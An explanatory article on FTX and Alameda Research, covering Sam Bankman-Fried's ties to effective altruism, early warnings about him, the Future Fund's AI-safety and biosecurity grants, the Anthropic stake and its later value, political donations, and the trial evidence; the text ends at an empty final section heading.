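# FTX and Alameda Research: their leaders, their ties to effective altruism and their funding of AI safety

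## Who led FTX and Alameda Research, and what tied them to effective altruism?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research traded cryptocurrency on its own account. Sam Bankman-Fried, an American trader, co-founded Alameda in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By the end of 2021, investors valued FTX at about $40 billion, and Bankman-Fried had promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. Both firms filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

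Customers of an exchange deposit dollars or coins and trade with one another. The exchange charges fees, but the deposits still belong to the customers. A bank lends out much of its deposits, so even a sound bank can run short if every depositor withdraws money at once. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill explained in an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), that this should not happen to an exchange. Bankman-Fried had publicly assured customers that FTX did not work like a bank.

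A trading firm such as Alameda bets its own money and whatever it has borrowed, and it keeps the profit or bears the loss. Alameda's best-known early trade was an arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In January 2018 bitcoin cost more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda moved up to $25 million a day to profit from the difference until the gap closed. After FTX launched, Alameda also became its main market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy and sell so that customers have someone to trade with. Bankman-Fried therefore controlled both an exchange that held customers' money and a trading firm that speculated on that exchange.

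Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, founded its main community-building organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). One of the movement's ideas is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Another is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists give particular weight to preventing human extinction, and therefore to pandemic prevention and AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm.

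### From MIT to Alameda

Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill. MacAskill dates the meeting to 2012; TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investigation from March 2023, dates it to 2013. MacAskill was touring universities for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he had helped to start, and someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, who was active on a forum about utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They had lunch before one of MacAskill's talks. Bankman-Fried said his parents, both law professors at Stanford, had brought him up to judge actions by their consequences. His main cause then was reducing the suffering of farm animals.

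The venture capital firm Sequoia, which had invested in FTX, later published a neater version of their meeting in a profile of Bankman-Fried. MacAskill urges him to "earn to give", Sequoia presents the logic as airtight, and Bankman-Fried answers, "Yep. That makes sense." Sequoia had withdrawn the profile by the time a reader quoted it from an archive, in a reply to *A personal statement on FTX*, which MacAskill posted in November 2022. In the account MacAskill gave Greenberg, Bankman-Fried was less decided and was weighing earning to give against politics and journalism. They met again six months later at a vegan conference, by which time Bankman-Fried had secured an internship at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. This impressed MacAskill because, in his experience, most people agreed with the argument and then did nothing.

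Bankman-Fried interned at Jane Street in the summer of 2013 and returned full time after graduating in 2014. He gave around half of his salary to animal charities and EA organisations, including CEA and 80,000 Hours. In September 2017 he left Jane Street, moved to Berkeley, California, and worked briefly as CEA's director of development. He also sat on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019.

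That autumn he founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. They planned to donate half the company's profits to EA causes, and many of the executives also meant to give away most of their salaries. "That was the pitch we gave people: this is an EA thing," Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at the firm, told TIME. Most of the first recruits were effective altruists, and few had traded in a financial market.

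Alameda's early money also came from EA donors. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor, lent the firm $110 million worth of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. People familiar with the firm told TIME that without such donors it would have taken months to raise anything close to that amount, and the terms would never have been as favourable. A few untested traders had more than $100 million to work with almost from the start, largely because they shared their lender's moral aims.

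### The split of April 2018

Within months the managers had turned against their chief executive, first of all over the firm's poor financial controls. Bouscal recalled that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had, while Bankman-Fried pushed for ever more trades and transfers. She said he also did not separate trading capital from the money that paid the firm's expenses. Another former colleague said that when the team introduced ordinary corporate controls, they found that he had taken dangerous shortcuts and in many cases hidden them.

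Early executives also had a grievance about ownership. According to a document that TIME reviewed, they believed Bankman-Fried had gone back on an arrangement that would have left him with 40% of the firm. Two people said he had instead registered himself as the sole owner.

In early April four executives called him to a conference room in the Berkeley office. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", "misreporting numbers" and "failing to update investors on poor performance". They alleged that he had dismissed calls for better accounting and had inflated the expected value (the probability-weighted average of possible results) of adding new exchanges. They also claimed that most employees thought him negligent and unethical, and that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone.

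Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would leave if he refused. Two people who were present said he sat in silence, then left. The next day he told the managers he would not step down. The four managers resigned, and roughly half of Alameda's 30 or so employees left with them. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose work visa depended on the firm, had to leave the country soon afterwards.

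The people who left have given different reasons. According to one later account, the managers quit because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about some $4 million in misplaced transfers. Ben West, who quit at the same time, has said that this was not his main motive and that it was not on the agenda for the meeting. Mac Aulay said publicly that she and others resigned "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics", as quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022).

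Bankman-Fried rebuilt the firm with a small group of allies and moved to Hong Kong. He started FTX in the spring of 2019 while still running Alameda, and in September 2021 he took FTX's senior staff to the Bahamas. He remained FTX's chief executive until the day it filed for bankruptcy.

### What EA leaders heard, and what they answered

Before and after the confrontation, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three prominent figures in the movement, according to four people who spoke to TIME. They were MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker that FTX's charitable foundation launched in 2022; and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-aligned funder. Mac Aulay reportedly warned them about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvres to take full ownership of a company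 he had promised to share, and his conduct towards subordinates.

TIME reported that at least three people personally warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, based on interviews and emails its reporter had seen. In one of those emails, a member of a group of senior EA figures wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bouscal gave a harsher account of a phone call in late 2018. She was near Mac Aulay during the call but not on the line, and she said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and "basically threatened Tara".

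One person with knowledge of the discussions told Semafor that CEA's trustees also weighed allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but the emails seen by TIME also show EA leaders debating, by the end of that year, whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board.

The people who raised concerns told TIME that they had not warned of specific lawbreaking and had not foreseen anything on the scale of FTX, and nobody has alleged criminal behaviour by the EA leaders. Prosecutors placed the start of the fraud in 2019, and FTX did not exist when the managers walked out, so no one could have reported the theft of its customers' deposits in 2018. But a claim that someone misreports numbers to investors bears directly on whether a charity should lend that person its name, whatever he does later.

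Beckstead and MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing a law firm's investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed CEA. Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill did not reply more fully until 2024, when he wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that his own lawyers had first advised him to stay silent, and that the investigators then objected to a post he had ready in March 2023 because it might influence other witnesses.

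MacAskill eventually answered that he had thought the affair was a quarrel over management. He told Greenberg that he had played no part in it and had mostly been in touch with those who left. They had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. MacAskill concluded that Alameda was a "big folly project" that would fall apart. When Alameda prospered instead and leading venture capital firms invested in FTX, he and others inferred that the early critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

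MacAskill cited the critics' own behavior as evidence that this reading was common. One person who had left kept most of his life savings on FTX. An investor closely involved in the dispute wrote to congratulate Beckstead on his new job at the foundation. The congratulation proves little, since by 2022 anyone who worked in the movement had reason to stay on good terms with its newest billionaire. The savings are stronger evidence, because a person who suspected theft would be unlikely to have left them there.

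MacAskill said he had gone back to the person he allegedly threatened. By his account, the conversation had been heated, but the person did not think he had meant to intimidate them, and he remembered it being about something other than Alameda. He has also explained why Bankman-Fried left the CEA board, which CEA would not discuss with TIME. He said he asked an investor close to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave, and the investor saw no need. According to MacAskill, a CEA employee then raised the question again, partly because CEA now employed unhappy former Alameda staff, and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down when the board was reformed in mid-2019.

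MacAskill remembers complaints about competence and appetite for risk, while TIME reported complaints about lying. Both accounts may be accurate, because different people left for different reasons and may have told him different things. But the document prepared for the April meeting lists dishonesty among the central charges, and it is hard to see how MacAskill, who was in touch with several of those who left, could have heard nothing of it.

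West offered a more limited defence in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023). He had given up the company he founded to join Alameda, stayed about three months, and blamed Bankman-Fried for what he saw as Alameda's failure. He recalled that the firm made less in that time than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. Still, parts of TIME's account did not match his experience. One source had told the magazine that Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy a critic's standing in the movement. West had openly advised prospective recruits not to join Alameda, and he knew of no repercussions. He had also left before anyone put his promised shares in writing, but Alameda paid him their value in cash anyway. He was more than 80% confident that the full story of the disputed ownership deal between the founders was more complicated.

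West conceded that poor records at a start-up were a reason to expect poor records at the mature company, and that he could plausibly have made a better prediction there. He was still puzzled by how bad the books turned out to be at a firm with audited accounts and major investors. West worked for CEA by the time he wrote this, so he had an interest in the question, but his concession counts against that interest. He concluded that charities should run checks on donors by default rather than wait until somebody is certain that a warning is true.

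CEA had begun vetting its donors. After American prosecutors charged another donor, Ben Delo, over weak anti-money-laundering controls at the cryptocurrency exchange he had co-founded, CEA hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year, Semafor reported. CEA announced this in early 2021, before FTX's large donations began. Such a check looks for criminal charges and suspicious money, so it would not have revealed what former colleagues had said about Bankman-Fried in private.

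Some people in the movement still had doubts. One who recorded forecasts estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their money, then lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022. The forecaster was worried about hacking or bad investments, not fraud.

Meanwhile, MacAskill's public support for Bankman-Fried had grown. He contacted Bankman-Fried again in early 2021 to ask whether he still meant to give his money away, and in 2022 became an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. That spring, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. In messages later made public through a lawsuit, Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" He wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a profitable investment that would leave him more to donate, and that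 he had no strong view of the idea himself. MacAskill has said that the two never spent time together as friends, although he called Bankman-Fried "my friend" in an invitation to a dinner for his 2022 book.

### The lieutenants

**Caroline Ellison** has the fullest EA history of the five. She was vice-president of the effective altruism club at Stanford, where she graduated in mathematics in 2016. She then traded at Jane Street and joined Alameda in March 2018, a few weeks before the split. She became its co-chief executive in October 2021 and sole chief executive in August 2022. After the collapse, she pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. In August 2026, some months after her release from prison, she took a full-time job at Manifund, a charity funding platform with close ties to the movement. She had worked there since July as "Carol", and she co-signed the announcement under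 that name (Chen and Carol, 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*). In it she apologised again for what she had done. One of the first commenters called the appointment "truly terrible judgment" and predicted that it would harm other EA organisations.

**Gary Wang**, a friend of Bankman-Fried's from MIT and a former Google engineer, co-founded FTX and was its chief technology officer until it collapsed. He later pleaded guilty. He has no documented EA posts or public advocacy, and his link to the movement was through Bankman-Fried and the firm.

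**Nishad Singh**, who had worked at Facebook, joined Alameda in its first months and later became FTX's director of engineering. Like most of the early staff, he was an effective altruist, and he stayed when half the staff left. He also pleaded guilty.

**Ryan Salame**, who had trained as an accountant, joined Alameda in 2019 and in 2021 became co-chief executive of FTX Digital Markets, the group's subsidiary in the Bahamas. He pleaded guilty to separate charges. He has no documented tie to effective altruism.

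**Brett Harrison** ran FTX US, the exchange for American customers. He joined in May 2021 from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm (Basar, 2022, *FTX US President Steps Down*). A profile in Fortune (2022) described him as a Harvard graduate who had once worked at Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had also worked. No EA link is documented for him either.

Harrison announced his resignation in late September 2022, six weeks before the bankruptcy, and said he would stay on as an adviser. He gave his reasons the following January in a 49-post Twitter thread. His relationship with Bankman-Fried and his deputies had reached "total deterioration" after months of disputes over how they managed FTX, according to The Block's *Ex-president of FTX US says relationship with SBF reached 'total deterioration'*. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reported that Harrison had complained to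 Bankman-Fried and Singh that FTX US lacked proper delegation of authority, a formal management structure and key staff. The company then cut his bonus sharply, and its lawyers told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried, which he refused to do. This is Harrison's own account, and he had good reason to distance himself from the firm when he published it. But he had not been at Alameda in 2018, and the missing controls he described are much the same as those the four managers had complained of.

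## What did FTX's money pay for in AI safety, pandemic prevention and politics?

Bankman-Fried shared the longtermists' worries about advanced AI and engineered pandemics, and he funded work to reduce both risks. In 2021 mutual acquaintances introduced him to Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who had just co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. Both men worried about the risks of powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

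In November 2026, Bankman-Fried spoke from prison to Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster. Asked about the threat AI poses to humanity's existence, he answered "less than 50%, more than 10%" and settled on about 25%, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*. He expected AI to take over parts of society piece by piece within five years, and said survival would depend on whether people and AI could coexist peacefully. He described the danger as AI that would "get bored of humanity and wipe it out", whereas AI safety researchers more often worry about systems that pursue goals people did not intend and treat human control as an obstacle. He gave no calculation for his 25%, which seems to be a rough personal guess.

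In the same interview he said that the good done by the Future Fund would have made FTX worthwhile if not for the fraud. Dellinger replied that the fraud had hurt many of the causes he meant to help. The fund lasted a little over eight months, so its grants had little time to show results, but its staff published a good deal about where the money went.

### The Future Fund

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. Beckstead, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a philosopher and legal scholar. Avital Balwit joined them a few months later. Aschenbrenner later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and Balwit went to Anthropic.

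At the launch, the team planned to give out at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Spending the larger amount depended on finding enough good projects and on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

In September 2022 the team offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It published its own estimates, giving a 20% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, by January 2043, and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the team saw a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and so die out or lose most of its future potential. An argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million.

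The prize was meant to inform the fund's spending, since a fund that thinks the risk is 3% should spend quite differently from one that thinks it is 75%. But entrants had to persuade the people whose beliefs they were challenging, and a good argument can fail to persuade a judge. FTX collapsed before the December deadline, and the fund never awarded the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. Bankman-Fried's later figure of 25% is not directly comparable with the fund's 15%, because the fund's figure assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 and counted only disasters from loss of control.

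The team treated its first year as a test of ways to give money away quickly. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. They went out through three channels:

| Channel | Number | Total | AI | Biorisk | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $11M | $1M | $7M |
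| Open call | 69 | $27M | $5M | $12M | $3M |
| Staff-led grants | 25 | $73M | $5M | $18M | $24M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $20M | $30M | $34M |

Because the team rounded its figures, the rows do not add up exactly. "Biorisk" also covers recovery from catastrophes.

**Regranting** let people outside the fund recommend grants. More than 100 of them had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and more than 50 others could recommend grants without a budget. The staff presumed that recommendations were sound, checked them for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended him for a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity instead.

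Beckstead and colleagues liked regranting best. They thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. They estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. These were the team's own judgements, made within months of the grants, when more than half of the regrantors had not yet recommended anything.

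The fund paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to spend. It did not publish their names. Some readers of the update asked for a list, because applicants without connections could not know whom to approach. Others replied that regrantors would be overwhelmed with requests and flattery, and that applicants would tailor their projects to what a known funder liked.

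**The open call** drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69, or 4%. The team had hoped that technology founders from outside the movement would start new projects, but few did. The team judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value as the open call for the time they took. A reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no EA contacts to work out a fundable idea. If so, the disappointing result may be due more to the deadline than to the open-call format.

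**Staff-led grants** averaged $2.9 million, compared with about $185,000 for a regrant. The staff gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants on nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues, and $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented secondary-school pupils.

Of the $132 million, about 15% ($20 million) went to AI, 23% to biorisk and 26% to effective altruism itself. Effective altruism was the fund's largest area of spending, and the fund's leader and adviser both came from the movement. AI received the most grants, 76, but they averaged about $260,000, while the biorisk grants averaged $1 million. The $20 million includes only direct spending on AI, and some of the money listed under effective altruism may also have drawn people into AI safety.

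The largest AI grant that Beckstead and colleagues described in detail was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself, hoping this would still work when answers became too hard to check. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Up to $490,000 went to a summer course in machine learning safety for as many as 100 students, and up to $250,000 went to AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI researchers about when machines would outperform people. Thomas Kwa, an individual researcher, received $37,500. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, received $6.5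 million between May and September 2022, according to the FTX estate.

In biosecurity, $1.2 million went to SecureBio, which was working on an early-warning system for outbreaks and on universal screening of synthetic DNA orders, to prevent people from buying the genes of dangerous pathogens. Another grant of $140,000 paid for research into whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses.

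The fund had awarded the $132 million but had not necessarily paid all of it. Several grants were for "up to" a set amount. The team expected to award another $25 million soon, and it had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used $31 million by mid-June. By September the fund had awarded about $160 million. When the team resigned in November, some grantees were still waiting for their money.

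### The Anthropic stake

Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic for about 13.5% of the company, 25 times as much as the Future Fund had awarded in total for AI by June 2022. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), dates the deal to October 2021. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and had not yet released its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's first big funding round, earlier that year, had raised $124 million. Tallinn, who had also lent money to Alameda, led that round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Open Philanthropy, took part.

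Other accounts place the FTX money in the Series B, a $580 million round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. The two dates probably describe different stages of the same deal. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) says that Alameda committed the money in October 2021 and that it turned into shares in the 2022 round. This is weak evidence, because the piece is an AI-written summary of another outlet's article.

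Alameda received 44,539,240 preferred shares in Anthropic. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company fails, and can usually exchange their shares for ordinary ones if it does well. Alameda's shares carried no vote, so Bankman-Fried could not use them to elect directors or influence how Anthropic built its models.

Dilution reduced Alameda's stake in Anthropic from 13.56% to 7.84% by 2024. Alameda kept the same number of shares, but the total grew as Anthropic issued shares to new investors.

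By then the stake belonged to the FTX estate, which had to raise cash for customers and creditors. A judge allowed the sale in February 2024. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reports that 24 buyers paid about $884 million in the first transaction. ATIC, an affiliate of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, bought about $500 million worth, Jane Street $100 million and a fund affiliated with Fidelity $45 million. The Ford Foundation also bought shares from the estate. The estate sold the rest about two months later for $452 million. It received about $1.34 billion in all, or $30 a share, for shares that had cost Alameda roughly $11 each. Grigera Naón says Jane Street bought the entire $1.34 billion stake, but her own article names other buyers, and the figures for the first sale also contradict her claim.

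Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Multiplying that price by Alameda's original share count gives $4.3 billion, which is ten times too low. On 17 September Anthropic had split its ordinary shares ten for one, as the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网, 2026) reported. The split covered both the voting Class A shares and the non-voting Class N shares. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company explains that the two classes differ only in voting and conversion rights, so Alameda's old holding would be worth the same in either. Preferred shares normally convert at a rate that takes account of splits. On that assumption:

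44,539,240 × 10 × $97.17 ≈ $43.28 billion

That is about 32 times what the estate received. It is a paper value, because selling so many shares in one day would have lowered the price.

Much larger figures have also circulated. In October EconoTimes multiplied 7.84% by a possible Anthropic valuation of $1.5 trillion to get $117.6 billion, but noted that this ignored any dilution after 2024. The market valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and 7.84% of that would be about $102 billion. But dilution would by then have reduced the old FTX shares to only about 3.3% of the company.

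The difference comes from new shares that Anthropic sold to later investors. If Alameda's 445 million shares, counted after the split, were 7.84% of Anthropic in 2024, the company had about 5.7 billion shares then. At $97.17 a share, a value of $1.3 trillion implies more than 13 billion shares. The cash from the new shares helped to raise the company's value, so applying the old percentage to the new value credits Alameda with part of the money that later investors put in.

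Bankman-Fried has criticised the bankruptcy managers for selling Alameda's stake in Anthropic. They could hardly have held a volatile private investment for years while customers waited to be repaid, and they sold it for more than two and a half times what Alameda had spent. The buyers in 2024 took on the risk that Anthropic would fail.

Whether the investment counts as AI safety funding depends partly on what kind of company Anthropic is. Its founders left OpenAI with safety as a declared aim, and it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". When Anthropic received the money, it was a small laboratory that needed expensive computing power and had no large technology company behind it. Some of the money must have paid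 for safety research, and a supporter could argue that this research needed access to the most capable models, which only a company building them would have.

But Alameda is not known to have required Anthropic to spend the money on safety, and Anthropic also used its funds to build and sell increasingly capable systems. People who think competition between AI companies is dangerous could conclude that the $500 million made matters worse. Unlike a donor to Ought or Levine, Alameda also kept a claim on the profits. It may have shared Anthropic's aims, but the prospect of a return was reason enough to buy shares.

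The stake is therefore best listed separately, as an investment in an AI developer with a safety mission. Adding it to the Future Fund's awards would give a total of $520 million for AI by mid-2022, but 96% of that would be a single purchase of shares. Prosecutors also traced the money for the purchase to FTX customers' deposits, which is another reason not to call it philanthropy. They asked the judge to keep the stake's rising value out of Bankman-Fried's trial.

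### Pandemic politics

FTX's leaders also put money into politics, where pandemic prevention was their main public cause. Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's younger brother, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress to spend about $30 billion on preparing for the next outbreak. The case for lobbying was that a government programme of that size would have been worth a thousand times the Future Fund's biorisk grants, so even a small chance of winning it could justify a large campaign.

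A second organisation, Protect Our Future, was a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. Bankman-Fried gave it $27 million for the 2022 elections, and it backed Democrats in primaries, where parties choose their candidates. In May 2022 he said he might spend as much as $1 billion on the 2024 presidential race, but by October he was calling that a "dumb quote".

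Protect Our Future's most expensive race was in Oregon's new sixth congressional district, where nine Democrats were competing for an open seat. It spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who had never run for office. Flynn had worked on AI governance at Oxford and technology policy at Georgetown, and he campaigned largely on preventing pandemics. House Majority PAC, a committee close to House Democratic leaders, also spent about $1 million on him.

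Flynn lost the primary on 17 May 2022 to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won about 37% of the vote. He came second with about 18%, or some 13,000 votes. Protect Our Future had spent roughly $800 for each vote he received. Salinas won the seat that November.

Critics saw a cryptocurrency billionaire trying to buy a seat in Congress for a stranger to local politics, and some suspected he wanted a friendly vote on cryptocurrency regulation. Hispanic Democrats in Congress were angry that House Majority PAC had opposed Salinas, who would be one of Oregon's first Latina representatives if elected. Both complaints became campaign issues, and the advertising that made Flynn known also drew attention to its funder.

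Many effective altruists had given Flynn their own money or travelled to Oregon to knock on doors. Afterwards, many of them thought the attempt had been reasonable, because open seats are rare and few members of Congress know much about pandemics. They thought he had needed stronger local ties and endorsements, and that the number of advertisements had probably put voters off. The result is consistent with that, but a single race cannot show how Flynn would have done with less money. The first few million dollars probably helped, since he was unknown and still finished ahead of seven other candidates, but it is much less likely that the last few million did.

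Protect Our Future also backed winners, including Lucy McBath in Georgia and Jasmine Crockett in Texas. Both had strong support from elsewhere, so it is difficult to credit the committee with their victories. Its donations were only the part of FTX's political spending that the public could see at the time. Singh and Salame later admitted to making illegal donations in their own names with the FTX group's money.

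## What did the trial establish, and did Bankman-Fried's ethics explain the fraud?

Ellison told a federal jury in New York in October 2023 that money for political donations had come from FTX's customers. Over four weeks, the jurors heard that billions of dollars of customers' deposits had also gone to investments, property and Alameda's lenders. On 2 November they convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts: two of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and five of conspiracy to commit fraud or launder money.

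### How the deposits reached Alameda

FTX at first had no bank account, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that belonged to Alameda or its subsidiary North Dimension. FTX showed each customer the right balance on the screen, but Alameda could spend the dollars. Wang testified that some of the money "went into Alameda's bank account instead", according to Judge Barrington Parker's account in the appeal, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

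Alameda could also draw money out of the exchange itself. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money if they put up collateral, and its software sold off the positions of anyone whose collateral ran short. Wang told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into the code. Alameda could keep withdrawing money even when its balance was below zero. Its credit line reached $65 billion, more than one and a half times investors' peak valuation of FTX.

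Market making requires some credit, so FTX had a legitimate reason to lend to Alameda. But Bankman-Fried told investors and journalists that FTX treated Alameda like any other trading firm, and he told customers that FTX did not invest their assets.

According to Ellison, Alameda first took about $1 billion of customers' money at once to buy back the stake in FTX held by Binance, a rival exchange. In 2020 she had worried that auditors would notice Alameda trading with customers' funds, but Bankman-Fried told her they would not look at that. *The FTX trial, day five*, by the independent journalist Molly White, also reports that in 2021 Bankman-Fried asked Ellison what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into young companies. She answered that Alameda would find it almost impossible to repay its loans if the lenders recalled them all at once, but he made the investments anyway. She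 believed that such a recall would force Alameda to use customers' money.

Customers' money also paid for property, political donations and the Anthropic shares. Singh objected to the sums going on celebrity endorsements and stadium deals.

Alameda's accounts looked healthy partly because of FTT, a token FTX had issued. Bankman-Fried told Ellison to list Alameda's large FTT holding at the market price, and to buy more whenever heavy selling threatened to push the price down. When defence lawyers suggested that both firms had been solvent on paper, Wang replied that nobody could have sold so many tokens for their listed value.

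In 2022 cryptocurrency prices crashed. Alameda's assets minus its debts fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June, and its lenders began recalling their loans. Much of its money was in tokens and private shares that it could not sell quickly. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' funds. She also drew up seven false balance sheets and showed them to him beside the true one. According to her account in Blockworks' *He said, she said*, he picked the seventh for Genesis, a large lender. Bankman-Fried testified that he did not recall discussing the alternatives.

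On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers began to withdraw. Binance then said it would sell its FTT, and Ellison publicly offered to buy all of it at $22 a token, which made the panic worse. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." FTX soon stopped paying withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. About $8 billion was missing, the amount stolen according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026).

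### What the witnesses admitted, and how Bankman-Fried answered

Ellison, Wang and Singh testified about their own crimes under cooperation agreements, in the hope of lighter sentences. Ellison had sent lenders false balance sheets and used customers' money to repay loans. Wang had helped to write the code that let Alameda take the money, and said he had known this was wrong because customers had never agreed to it. Singh had backdated transactions to inflate FTX's revenue and signed blank cheques for political donations. He said he told Bankman-Fried that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX, and that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised". Singh wanted to resign because he was taking part in something "heinously criminal", but he stayed.

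Other evidence makes it hard to believe the defence's suggestion that Wang was telling prosecutors what they wanted to hear. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, described a secretly recorded meeting in November 2022, before Ellison had made any deal with prosecutors. Her staff asked who had decided to repay loans with customers' money, and she said Sam had. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried had asked him for legal justifications for the missing funds and was not surprised to hear that the facts supported none.

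Bankman-Fried testified in his own defence. He denied defrauding anyone and said his biggest mistake was running FTX without a risk management team. He said he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, but thought customers were safe because Alameda's assets still exceeded its debts, including that one, by about $10 billion. He said he deleted the "FTX is fine" message when falling prices had wiped out nearly all of that surplus. He still describes the collapse as "a run on the bank".

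His answer is about net worth, but FTX had told customers that it was holding their money. It was not, whatever Alameda's other assets were worth. The surplus also depended on prices that Alameda could not have obtained in a hurried sale.

American law forbids giving political money in another person's name, because doing so hides who is paying. Bankman-Fried gave openly, mostly to Democrats. Singh's name went on donations to Democratic and liberal causes, and Salame's on donations to Republicans. According to Brave New Coin, a cryptocurrency news site, Ellison said Salame had received $35 million, which he reportedly took as a loan and used for Republican contributions. The arrangement bought access to both parties while hiding that the money came from one source. Singh and Salame pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried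 because the Bahamas had not extradited him for it, but they still used the donations as evidence of where the stolen money went.

### Did his ethics lead to the crime?

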